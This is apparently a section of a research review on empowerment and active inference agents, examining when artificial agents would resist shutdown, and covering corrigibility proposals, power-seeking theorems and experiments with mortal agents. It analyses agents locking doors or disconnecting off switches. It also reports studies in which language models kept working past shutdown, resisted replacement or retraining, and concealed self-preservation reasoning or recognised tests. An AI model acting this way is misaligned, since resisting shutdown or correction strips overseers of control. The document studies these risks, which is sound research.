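An agent that maximises empowerment chooses the ledge, while an active inference agent with a strong preference for being on rejects it. The two agree if the empowerment agent looks three or more steps ahead, or if *P(off)* rises to 0.10.

The two accounts differ more sharply on the sealed room, where empowerment is zero at every horizon. Suppose the robot is at the door as a storm approaches. If it stays outside, it has a 99% chance of being destroyed, but if it survives, it will have the four moves of the open floor. Its expected empowerment is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 bits outside and zero inside, so the empowerment agent stays outside. The risk is 4.50 nats outside and 0.010 nats inside, so the active inference agent goes in.

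A longer horizon would save the empowerment agent only if it could later get free. If the clamps released it after ten steps, a horizon of 12 would include two steps of free movement, worth 4 bits. Staying outside would be worth at most 0.01 × 24 = 0.24 bits, so the agent would go in. The agents that sealed themselves in caves to escape the lava could dig their way out later, so they kept some of their options.

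The active inference agent makes the opposite mistake. The sealed room is as safe as the open floor, so an agent whose only preference is to stay on has no reason to choose the floor. Its designer would have to add another preference, such as one for moving around or getting work done. Expected information gain would favor the floor only if the agent had something to learn there.

For a maximum occupancy agent, the value of the room depends on how the modeller counts actions. If the clamps leave the robot's four commands available but ineffective, choosing among them is still worth ln 4 per step, the same as on the floor. If the clamps remove the commands, the room is worth nothing, the same as death. Empowerment is the same in both cases because commands that have no effect add nothing to it.

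### When both agents preserve themselves

An agent that maximises empowerment will preserve itself if death ends its influence over what it senses and if staying alive gives it more options within its horizon, after allowing for the chance that it dies before using them. Its horizon must be long enough for the loss of future options to count, but not so long that every course of action seems to end in death. It also needs a safe place to go where it keeps some control. If the only safe place is the sealed room, where it has no control, it won't preserve itself, however long its horizon is.

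An active inference agent will preserve itself if its preference distribution penalizes death enough to outweigh the appeal of uncertain outcomes and of learning something new. The penalty has to account for the whole future the agent would lose, and the agent's precision has to be high enough for the penalty to affect its actions. Active inference agents and empowerment-maximizing agents both also need a model that correctly predicts which actions are fatal.

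When the safest course also leaves an agent with the most control, as with the upright pole, an empowerment agent and an active inference agent that prefers to stay alive can behave almost identically, and both preserve their own existence. When safety and control conflict, the empowerment agent may give up its life for a small chance of keeping control, while the active inference agent may give up all control to stay alive.

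## Whether either objective makes an artificial agent resist shutdown

Switching a robot off reduces its empowerment to zero, so Guckelsberger and Salge inferred that a robot driven by empowerment "would try to hinder an external force from shutting it down". They offered this in support of their definition of death, but such resistance would also be a problem for anyone who has to service the robot. The inference holds if the robot can foresee the shutdown and act to prevent it, though a repair can sometimes change the result. An active inference agent may resist shutdown or welcome it, depending on the preferences its designer gives it.

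### What an off switch costs an empowerment maximiser

Suppose the robot from the earlier examples is on the open floor, where it has four moves and therefore 2*n* bits of empowerment over *n* steps. An engineer is walking towards its off switch. The robot can lock the door and keep running, or leave the door open. If the engineer will switch it off for good, leaving the door open scores 0 bits and locking it scores 2*n*, so the robot locks the door.

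A temporary shutdown also counts against the engineer. If the robot is off for *m* steps, its commands do nothing during that time, which leaves it *n − m* steps and 2(*n − m*) bits. This is always less than 2*n*, so the robot refuses even a harmless pause of one step. But suppose the engineer uses the pause for a repair that raises the number of moves from 4 to 16. The robot then has 4 bits for each remaining step, or 4(*n − m*) in total, and it accepts the repair when *n* is greater than 2*m*. For a pause of ten steps, the scores in bits are:

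| Horizon (steps) | Staying on | Permanent shutdown | Pause only | Pause with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 180 | 360 |

The robot must look further ahead to accept a pause for a smaller improvement. If the repair adds only one move, the robot gets 2.32 bits per step afterwards, and it accepts a ten-step pause only if it looks at least 73 steps ahead.

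Preventive maintenance is harder to arrange. Suppose the robot will break down permanently in 50 steps unless the engineer services it, and the service takes ten steps and gives it no new moves. A robot with a horizon of 30 doesn't foresee the breakdown, so it refuses the service, even though it needs it as much now as it will later. About 20 steps later, the breakdown comes within its horizon, the value of staying on drops to zero, and the robot lets the engineer in.

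The robot resists only if the shutdown is in its model, falls within its horizon and is avoidable. No one has to assign a low score to being off, but the robot's model must predict that pressing the switch will stop its commands from working. Otherwise, the robot will do nothing as the engineer approaches. The model needn't be explicit, since Guckelsberger and Salge mention research in which a neural network learned from past experience to act as if it were maximising empowerment. But permanent shutdown is hard to learn about from experience, because the agent records nothing afterwards.

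Whether the robot resists shutdown depends on how far ahead it looks and whether it can avoid the shutdown. If it looks ten steps ahead, its empowerment is 20 bits whether or not the engineer will arrive in 20 steps. By the time the shutdown affects its score, the door may be out of reach. If the engineer has a remote control that the robot can't block, every action leads to the same 0 bits, so the robot has no reason to prefer one action over another.

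A robot may resist shutdown even when it is unlikely to succeed. If locking the door works only 1% of the time, a robot with a horizon of ten steps still gains an expected 0.2 bits by trying and none by giving in. A robot facing only a pause has more to lose if a failed attempt would lead to permanent shutdown. With a horizon of *n* steps, it then resists a pause of *m* steps only when its chance of success is above 1 − *m/n*. For a horizon of 100 and a pause of ten steps, that chance must be above 90%.

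Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, simulated a robot that a safety mechanism switches off whenever a person comes too close. The robot's empowerment was zero inside that distance and low just outside it, where the person's next few steps might bring them into range. An agent that moves toward higher empowerment therefore keeps away from people. Better prediction of where the person was heading shifted the low-empowerment area and sharpened its edge, so the robot could safely stay closer on the side the person was walking away from.

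Salge and Polani report the same effect in a computer game, where a companion character avoided standing in line with the player because the player could shoot it. The character's model treated all of the player's possible actions as equally likely. The programmers reduced the problem with a "trust" assumption, under which the character predicts that the player will never do anything that removes all of the character's empowerment. A robot that trusts its operator in this way won't flee from her, because its model leaves out the possibility that she will shut it down. Its good behaviour therefore depends on a prediction that is false whenever she intends to switch it off.

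### Shutdown as a preferred outcome

For an active inference agent, the same choice depends on *P(off)*, the preferred probability of being off. Suppose that permitting the shutdown leads to being off for certain, and resisting leads to being on for certain. The risk over one step is then −ln *P(off)* for permitting and −ln(1 − *P(off)*) for resisting. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

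| *P(off)* | Risk of permitting (nats) | Risk of resisting (nats) | Probability of permitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.90 |

The last column repeats the first because the softmax function undoes the logarithm, so the agent permits shutdown exactly as often as its designer set it to expect shutdown. A precision above 1 or a longer horizon makes the agent more likely to choose the option it already prefers. Every row uses the same calculation, so any drive to stay on comes from the preferences.

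A *P(off)* of 0.90 is a poor setting for a useful robot, because a robot that can reach its own switch will turn itself off nine times in ten without being asked. The designer wants it to turn off when someone asks, and not before.

The philosopher David Thorstad illustrates this kind of preference with his dog. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, tells it, the dog would rather eat the unmentionable thing it has found than drop it, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it would rather obey. An active inference agent can have a similar conditional preference if its distribution covers requests as well as outcomes. Suppose the designer chooses these probabilities:

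| Outcome | Preferred probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody asks, robot stays on | 0.90 |
| Somebody asks, robot goes off | 0.08 |
| Somebody asks, robot stays on | 0.01 |
| Nobody asks, robot goes off | 0.01 |

Once somebody has asked it to shut down, the robot complies with a probability of 89%, and if nobody asks, it stays on with a probability of 99%. But it also strongly prefers not to be asked. Hiding from the engineer has a risk of 0.105 nats, while meeting her and complying has a risk of 2.526 nats, so when the robot can hide, it does so 92% of the time.

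Thorstad discusses a standard from another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, that rules this out. It requires an agent to shut down when somebody presses the button, to neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and to otherwise pursue its goals competently. The designer could try to meet the second condition by assigning a preferred probability of 0.49 to each of the two good outcomes, being asked and complying or being left alone, and 0.01 to each of the bad ones. Either good outcome, if certain, then has a risk of 0.713 nats, but an even chance of one or the other has a risk of only 0.020 nats. The robot would therefore try to make the chance of being asked 50%, matching its preferred distribution as it did when it went onto the ledge.

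An agent can also resist shutdown when its preference distribution doesn't include being on or off. Suppose a robot's only preference is for a cup of coffee to reach its owner, with a preferred probability of 0.99, and that it succeeds nine times in ten if left running. Its risk is 0.14 nats if it resists shutdown and 4.61 nats if it permits it, because then no coffee will arrive. It therefore permits shutdown about 1% of the time, almost exactly as often as if its designer had set *P(off)* to 0.01.

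### Self-preservation as a design goal

Salge and Polani think engineers should want robots to tend to protect themselves. They start from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules under which a robot must protect people, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. They doubt that robots can reliably interpret words such as "harm", so they look for quantities that would produce similar behaviour without language. They also think the usual safety measure, a switch that stops everything, is crude, because stopping may be the most dangerous thing a robot can do if it is holding something up or keeping someone alive.

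"Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics" proposes three quantities. The robot's own empowerment replaces the law of self-protection. Human empowerment, the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to that person's sensors, replaces the law against harm. In one simulation, a laser blocked a person's way, and the robot could stand in the beam without being damaged. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood there, so a robot maximising human empowerment would move into the beam. Transfer empowerment, measured from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, partly replaces the law of obedience. A robot that always responds to a gesture in the same way gives the person more influence over what it senses, and the person can learn to use the gesture as a command.

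With the safety mechanism, transfer empowerment was highest where the robot's own empowerment began to fall, in a ring around the person at about the shutdown distance. It was highest there because the person could stop the robot or leave it running by taking a step. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared variable is limited, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none. Whether the robot is running is such a variable, and an off switch gives control of it to the person.

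Salge and Polani consider three ways of settling conflicts between the three quantities. One is a strict order like Asimov's, with human empowerment first. They reject it because some action nearly always raises human empowerment slightly, so the robot would almost never consider the other two. Another is a weighted sum, which Guckelsberger and colleagues used for the companion in the game. When enemies threatened both characters, the companion first saved itself, letting the player take minor damage, and then rescued the player. Salge and Polani think this might be in the player's interest, since keeping the companion alive matters more to the player than avoiding a small injury.

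A weighted sum is riskier when the threat to the robot comes from the person. Suppose the robot on the floor has a horizon of ten steps, the person has a single chance to switch it off for good, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they will. Leaving the switch connected gives the robot an expected 10 bits, and disconnecting it gives 20. A working switch doubles the number of situations the person can bring about, which adds 1 bit of human empowerment and 1 bit of transfer empowerment. With equal weights, disconnecting the switch adds 10 bits to the sum and removes only 2, so the robot disconnects it. The robot leaves the switch connected only if the designer gives each of the person's bits more than five times the weight of each of the robot's. With a longer horizon, the person's bits would need even more weight.

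Salge and Polani prefer to have the robot maximise human empowerment over a long enough horizon. They conjecture that it would then also protect itself and respond to people, because people build robots to extend their own options, and a broken or unresponsive robot can't do that. In their example, a robot can save every robot on Earth by giving one person a scratch. Asimov's laws forbid the scratch, but over a long horizon, losing the robots would reduce human empowerment far more than the scratch would.

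Under this proposal, the robot would protect itself only for people's sake, but it would still resist being switched off whenever its model predicted that they would have fewer options without it. A person who wanted to get rid of the robot might have to convince it that they would be better off.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the idea with a different measure. They object that channel capacity isn't clearly connected to people's ability to reach their goals and ignores the mistakes people make. They measure a person's power in a given situation as

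*log₂ Σ C(g)²*,

where *C(g)* is roughly the probability that the person would attain goal *g* if they had it, reduced if the goal takes a long time. The sum covers every goal in a broad list of possible goals, so the system doesn't need to know which of them the person actually has. Somebody who could attain any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits, as with empowerment. The square favours reliability, so four goals that each succeed half the time count for no more than one certain goal. For groups, the measure gives most weight to the people with least power.

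Heitzig and Potham argue that a system with this objective would follow orders, accept correction, and protect both people and itself. It might accept correction because disconnecting its off switch would reduce the number of goals a person can attain. Suppose a person has 129 possible goals: 64 they can attain without the robot, 64 they can attain with its help, and switching it off. If the robot leaves the switch connected, the person can attain all 129, because they press it only when they want the robot off. If it disconnects the switch, they can attain 128.

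This result holds only if people with other goals press the switch by mistake no more than about 0.8% of the time. Above that rate, the expected loss of the robot's help would outweigh the one extra goal, and the robot would do better to disconnect the switch. The switch would be worth more if many of the listed goals involved the robot being off. Getting a system to accept shutdown in this way requires the designer to count goals carefully and the system to assign a low probability to human error.

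*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defends the strict ordering that Salge and Polani reject. It represents shutdown as an absorbing state with zero reward from then on, much as the empowerment models do, and proves that no single reward can satisfy all the standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of this kind. It therefore gives the agent several rewards in strict order of priority, so that safety rules about shutdown apply before the agent considers its task. Salge and Polani's objection has less force here because most actions fully satisfy a rule against tampering with the switch, so the lower priorities can decide among them. Ranking human empowerment first would rarely leave such a choice, since it can nearly always go a little higher.

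### Staying on as a means to other goals

The coffee robot resisted shutdown even though survival was not one of its goals. Many researchers expect the same of capable agents in general, since most goals are hard to achieve once an agent is switched off. The best-known formal version of this argument is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Thorstad (2026) restates and criticises them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

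Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. They then ask which choices are optimal under most ways of assigning the same set of rewards to the states. For example, if an agent must settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is being off, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to those states. Being off gets the highest reward in only six of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. Their general theorem is that a choice that opens up at least as many possible futures as another is optimal under at least as many of these assignments. They conclude that agents that are optimal on average "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

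Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible rewards. This is close to empowerment, since both rise with the number of futures an agent can choose among. But in their model the agent seeks power as a means to reward, whereas an empowerment maximiser's goal is to have the options themselves.

Thorstad accepts that staying on is useful for many goals, but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may give up a useful means when it conflicts with something else it values. Thorstad argues mainly against the further claim that agents would go as far as disempowering humanity, but his distinction between what is useful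 to an agent and what it will pursue also applies to shutdown.

He also objects to counting rearranged rewards. An agent acts on the rewards it has, and training doesn't assign them at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and his helping isn't a matter of luck just because he could do many worse things to her. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that all rewards consistent with an agent's training are equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is no less likely to steal an albino one.

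One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it. Thorstad argues that either designers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict behaviour.

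An empowerment maximiser would go to Dreamland. If the network has 1,000 states that its sensors can tell apart, and the sensors keep the same trace of its moves as on the floor, it has almost 10 bits per step there and only 2 on the floor. It has no other goal that would make Dreamland pointless. Once inside, it can no longer affect the door or the switch, so it cannot prevent the engineer from turning it off. Offering such an agent a place where it has more empowerment may therefore be more effective than asking it to stop.

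Thorstad's other arguments are less reassuring about empowerment. He criticises a theorem by Thornley, which shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to stop people pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes what a reasonable agent expects, because it is evidence that carrying on would do harm. The agent may also care about respecting the request. But an agent that maximises only its own empowerment doesn't care about harm to others or about requests. It learns from the request only that a shutdown is coming, which gives it more time to prevent it. The critics have weakened the argument that most goals lead to resistance, but their objections don't apply to the goal of maximising empowerment. Whether an active inference agent resists shutdown again depends on whether its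 designer included preferences about people.

One proposed remedy trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who rewarded simulated agents for choosing shorter and longer runs equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in the run they got. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. On the single choice of whether to permit a shutdown, they would resemble an active inference agent with a *P(off)* of 0.50. Thorstad objects that this wastes much useful work, because the agent is just as likely to stop early when the longer run offers far more coins. Other designers build agents that are meant to die.

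Self-preservation can also become an end by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study systems that learn their rewards from people's choices. People often choose something for what it leads to, but a common learning method treats it as valuable in itself. In their basic example, an agent passes through an unpleasant intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a valuable one that it can't revisit for a long time. If the valuable state is worth 20 and the wait between visits averages 100 steps, the intended behaviour earns about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate state a value of 1, the agent can collect 1 per step in learned reward by staying there forever, while its true reward is −1 per step.

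An agent that learns to value whatever is useful to a person may resist shutdown even when that person's goal is for it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful to that person, so the agent learns to value them and may then stay on to keep taking them. This case is hypothetical, though an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* reportedly stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to finish the level. The case suggests that a designer can give an agent a drive to stay on while trying to make it willing to shut down.

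### Resistance without either objective

Language models now provide a test of whether an agent needs one of these objectives to resist shutdown. Developers train them to predict text and then to give responses that people or automated graders rate highly. Neither kind of training involves calculating empowerment or expected free energy. One could describe a language model, or even a pebble, in terms of the free-energy principle, but the description wouldn't give it an objective.

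Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models kept working past the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Explicitly telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the result and that nobody should infer too much from one task.

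In a much broader study, *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from six developers in 142 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. The agent has simulated tools, so the researchers could check what it did as well as what it wrote. They count an episode as self-preservation if the agent tries, for whatever reason, to stop, delay or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, limit it or retrain it. A protest counts even if the agent then complies, but checking the facts first does not.

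Agents met this definition in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, so neither objective is necessary for resistance. In 70% of the episodes with resistance, the outcome the person needed never happened. Resistance varied widely by model, from 4% of episodes for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two models from one developer, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, were near opposite ends of this range.

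The agents cited their own fate in 37% of the self-preservation episodes, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Because a stated reason need not be the real one, Zhang and colleagues treat these statements as separate evidence, and they tested them by changing the scenarios. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, episodes in which it blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Episodes in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while those in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. When the scenario ensured that somebody else could do the work, the cases that cited the task halved and the others did not change.

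They also compared pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who would bear the cost:

| Decision | First version | Second version | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label data for training a monitor | It will monitor the agent | It will monitor another agent or a person | 21% and 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion | The score changes nothing | 24% and 5% |
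| Delete the agent's own memory | It holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | It holds no such notes | 54% and 10% |
| Choose which services to cut | An ordinary tool would go | The agent would go | 64% and 51% |

The first two pairs are good evidence that consequences for the agent itself affect what it does. The third shows that agents often resist for the sake of other people. In the fourth, agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves (the difference could be due to chance), so much of what looks like self-preservation there is reluctance to cut anything.

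None of this establishes a motive, because an agent that stays on to complete its task could produce the same figures as one playing a character afraid of death. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes that such behaviour is most likely a pattern that models picked up from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. That would explain why the behaviour appears without any objective that calls for it. But human writing also has many people who finish the job and protect others, so the proposal fits all three stated reasons and is hard to test against them.

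The models' private reasoning helps a little. Zhang and colleagues had records of it for three models. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 self-preservation episodes, but told the person so in only 17 of those 35. Another, Kimi K3, reasoned mostly about the users who depended on it. It also judged the situation to be a test in 95% of its episodes, so its behaviour may not reliably show what it would do outside a test. Some of the count is also debatable, because Claude Haiku 5.5 often handed the decision back to the person. The researchers scored this as delay, though they acknowledge that deferring can be reasonable.

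The pattern across decisions doesn't closely match either formal objective. Agents showed self-preservation most often, at 69%, when asked to give up access or computing power, while decisions about accepting shutdown ranked near the middle. An agent that maximised empowerment would resist permanent shutdown at least as strongly as any loss of access, because shutdown would reduce its empowerment to zero bits, the lowest possible value. An active inference agent whose only preference was to stay on would give up access without objection. The scenarios differ in other ways, so the ordering is weak evidence about motive, but it doesn't support the idea that these models are protecting one simple quantity.

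## Proposals to build artificial agents that can die

Some researchers want to build machines that have a drive to stay in operation and a real possibility of failure, although designers usually treat such a drive as a hazard. They argue that things can matter to a machine only if it has something to lose, and that a vulnerable machine would learn to care about others. The first claim rests on philosophical argument. Researchers have begun testing the second in simulations, where agents have so far helped each other reliably only when a designer built each other's needs into their objectives.

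### Meaning and self-sustaining habits

The argument about meaning starts from an old difficulty in AI. A household robot may store thousands of facts, any of which could affect what it should do next, and it can't check them all. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, argue that organisms avoid this difficulty because they have needs. A hungry animal doesn't have to work out that food is relevant. The information in a computer means something only to the people who use it.

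Kiverstein and his co-authors start from Froese and Ziemke's design principles but accept that engineers have found it hard to build a robot that produces itself, so they take up Di Paolo's suggestion to build robots that acquire habits. Smoking, for example, is a habit that sustains itself, because repeating it maintains the nerve and muscle processes it depends on. The habit fades if the smoker stops, and it doesn't benefit the smoker's health. A robot with a network of such habits would have what they call sensorimotor autonomy. A situation would be good or bad for the robot depending on whether it let the habits continue, so the robot would stand to lose a way of behaving even if its body was safe.

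Kiverstein and colleagues ask whether the free-energy principle can model such a network, and they are hopeful that it can. The principle alone is too general, since it also covers pendulums, so they turn to agents that choose between courses of action by expected free energy. Their main example is a 2020 simulation by Tschantz and colleagues of a bacterium that seeks food by alternating straight runs with random tumbles. The agent ran when it expected the concentration of food to rise, and tumbled when that seemed more worthwhile, partly for what it could learn. Kiverstein and colleagues treat the change in free energy over time as feedback on how well the agent is doing, and see a minimal form of agency in its use of that feedback.

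The simulation only weakly supports the proposal. They set out to model a habit that would fade without practice, but nothing in their description of the simulation corresponds to one. The agent's preference for food was also part of its generative model, as *P(off)* was for the robot on the ledge. They say that turning their argument into formal models is future work.

They also report Froese and Shigeru Taguchi's 2019 objection that an organism exists because of what it does, which is not true of any simulated agent. Froese and Taguchi add that meaning cannot make a difference in a deterministic simulation, because the program already determines what the agent will do. This second objection seems weaker, because it would apply equally to an organism whose chemistry was deterministic. The first is the same problem that Di Paolo and Thompson found with a simulated cell whose decay term does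 not itself decay.

### From mortality to care

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, by Leonardo Christov-Moore, Arthur Juliani and colleagues, makes the most ambitious case for mortal machines. Its authors include Daniel Polani, who helped to invent empowerment, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. They reach care in five steps:

1. The agent is part of its environment. In most simulations, the world can't damage an agent's sensors, motors or decision rule. Here it can, so an agent might lose a limb, or need some resource to keep its eyesight sharp.
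2. The agent drifts towards terminal states, in which none of its actions has any effect. In ordinary reinforcement learning, reaching such a state just starts the next episode. A mortal agent gets no reset, and it has to keep spending energy to stay away from these states.
3. The agent therefore needs a homeostatic drive, which is a drive to keep itself out of terminal states.
4. It can't foresee everything it will need, so it prepares by keeping as many options as possible, which means maximising empowerment over a long horizon.
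5. Other agents can widen or narrow those options. Over a long horizon, the agent does better by protecting their ability to act, because together they can reach futures that neither could reach alone.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also argue that vulnerability affects what an agent counts as part of itself. A vulnerable agent doesn't fully control even its own body, so it can't define itself as whatever it fully controls. They expect it to include whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with, which may extend to other agents. They call this a "slippery slope" towards care.

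All of this is argument, and the fourth step does not always follow from the third. In the sealed room example, maximising empowerment kept the robot out in the storm.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect mortality to make agents cautious. An agent that has learned that a smashed glass jar is much harder to restore than an opened one should avoid gambles it can't undo, and they present this caution as a safeguard for powerful systems. But permanent shutdown is the least reversible event such an agent can face, so the same caution gives the agent a reason to resist it.

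They accept that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares our priorities. They give no evidence for the second claim. Shared vulnerability can also lead to conflict, as when two shipwrecked sailors fight over one life jacket.

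The proposed tests are simulations in which the environment can degrade each part of an agent. Its sensors could lose precision as damage builds up, and its motors could weaken as its energy runs low. The simulation could also erase some of the agent's memories at random, or reduce its available computing power as it heats up. Researchers would measure how well agents avoid terminal states, then put agents with different weaknesses together and see what kinds of cooperation emerge, including when the agents have to compete.

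### Whether care follows

The closest experiment gives the argument little support. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents that needed energy, only one of which had food. At each step, the agent with food could eat or pass food to its partner, and the simulation ended if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps in a row. When the agent with food learned only to keep its own energy up, it rarely passed any, even if it could see that its partner was hungry. It learned to share when Yoshida and Man added the partner's energy deficit, at half weight, to its own.

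They found the same in a corridor, where the agent had to carry food to a trapped partner, and in an open field, where an accident could immobilise either agent until the other fed it. In one version of the corridor, the agent had to read its partner's hunger from outward signs. It could train a decoder for these signs on its own body, because both agents expressed hunger in the same way. The table gives the average number of steps that the pair survived:

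| What the agent had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Information about its partner's hunger | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Partner's deficit added to its own | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these experiments in support of their view because care appeared once the agent's self-regulation extended to its partner. But the experimenters made that extension by adding a term to the formula, so it didn't develop through the agents living with their partners.

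The result doesn't refute the argument either. These agents weren't maximising empowerment, and their deaths weren't permanent, because the simulation restarted. Yoshida and Man's formula rewarded an agent only for reducing its deficit, so a well-fed agent had nothing to lose when its partner starved and the simulation ended. A fair test would use agents that lose a valuable future when they die, and leave the partner out of the objective.

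Even an agent built to care for another can put itself first when their interests conflict. In the first experiment, an agent's own hunger adds 2.94 to the quantity it tries to reduce, and its partner's hunger adds 1.47. If both were hungry and only one meal was left, eating it would remove 2.94 and passing it would remove 1.47, so the agent would eat. It could share in the experiment because the food never ran out. To give up the last meal, it would have to weigh its partner's hunger more heavily than its own.

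Care based on empowerment has a different weakness because it depends on how useful the other agent is. Suppose a helper gives our robot 16 moves on the floor instead of four. The helper's battery fails, and reviving it would hold the robot still for ten steps. Over *n* steps, the robot gets 2*n* bits if it walks away and 4(*n* − 10) bits if it revives the helper, so it revives the helper only if it looks more than 20 steps ahead. If a spare helper is available, the robot gets 4*n* bits without reviving the first one, so it never does, however far ahead it looks.

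Christov-Moore and colleagues might answer that the robot would come to treat its helper as part of itself. But it would be most likely to do this with an agent that is reliable and easy to coordinate with. Eldercare is one of the uses they have in mind, and a confused patient who resists help is neither, so the robot would have the least reason to care for the people who need care most.

They also cite the agent that opened a fence for its pet when the pet's movements counted towards the agent's score. They call this "proto-altruistic" because the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let the pet move around. But the maximum occupancy principle rewards varied states of any kind, so the agent would have done the same for an inanimate object whose movements counted towards its score.

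Shared vulnerability can produce exploitation as well as cooperation. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) proposes a population of computing units that compete for a limited supply of simulated energy and dissolve when they run out. Zare argues that the units could not game a reward function because there would be none, although he grants that the energy rule is a designed selection criterion. The proposal is purely theoretical, but he points to two older programs, Tierra and Avida, in which self-copying digital organisms competed for scarce computing resources. Some of these organisms evolved to cooperate, and others became parasites.

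### Viability variables

An engineer can give a machine something to protect without deciding whether it could ever care about anything. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews research on interoception, the body's sensing of its own internal state, and turns it into a design. The machine tracks viability variables such as its energy, temperature and mechanical strain, each with a preferred range. A homeostatic cost *c* adds up how far the variables are outside their ranges, with a weight for each, and the machine's reward at each step is

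*r = r(task) − λc*,

where *λ* sets how much the machine's condition counts against its work. The variables can also change how the machine chooses. When its battery is low, it might stick to actions it knows well, or search more widely for a charger.

Candia-Rivera distinguishes interoception from ordinary monitoring. A battery gauge that only displays a number is telemetry, but it becomes interoceptive when its reading helps regulate what the machine does. He also sets measurable requirements. The machine must estimate its own condition accurately, keep that condition within bounds when something disturbs it, respond to its own uncertainty, and change its subgoals when its condition worsens.

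He suggests that subtracting the cost may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If the cost is one unit for every percentage point that the battery falls below 20%, and *λ* is 2, the penalty at 15% is 10, so the machine will still run its battery down to that level for a reward of 12. To rule this out, the designer would need a penalty that grows without bound near the point of failure, or a hard limit that no reward can override.

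Candia-Rivera claims much less about meaning than Christov-Moore and colleagues do. He writes that artificial systems have no existential concern, and he uses "meaning" only for the links between a machine's surroundings, its internal variables and its actions. This fits the formula well because a designer chooses the ranges, as with the robot whose inputs were labelled hunger and thirst.

### Simulated death

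Few experiments have isolated what irreversible death adds to an agent. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built a simulated agent whose health starts at 350 and can only fall. In each encounter, a partner makes a request, politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can answer or refuse, and it can appeal for protection or offer its answer in exchange for protection. Speaking and answering reduce its health, but if the partner agrees to protect it, the agent avoids that round's routine health loss. Over 60 encounters, the agents learned which kind of plea worked with which kind of request.

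Chen and Chen then continued 400 of these lives under three conditions. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, the experimenters restored the agent's health after every round. In the third, its health never changed. The right plea raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in all three, so the agents could still use what they had learned about language when they couldn't die. A successful plea left the agent healthier in the next round only in the first condition. In that condition, agents that used everything they had learned about their partners survived about one round longer, out of a possible 40, than agents that ignored differences between partners and requests.

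Much of this follows from the set-up. Restoring an agent's health necessarily erases any benefit from the round before. In the two conditions without lasting damage, the agents also worked for a score that didn't include health, so their health couldn't affect their choices. The experiment shows that Chen and Chen connected speech to survival, but not that mortality made anything meaningful to the agent. They say that self-production and norms arising from the system's own organisation would be a stronger achievement.

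The agent is also a poor model of self-maintenance because it can only slow its decline, by persuading others to protect it, whereas an organism rebuilds what it loses. The health score is also only a number, so the processor running the simulation is in the same condition whether the score is 350 or zero.

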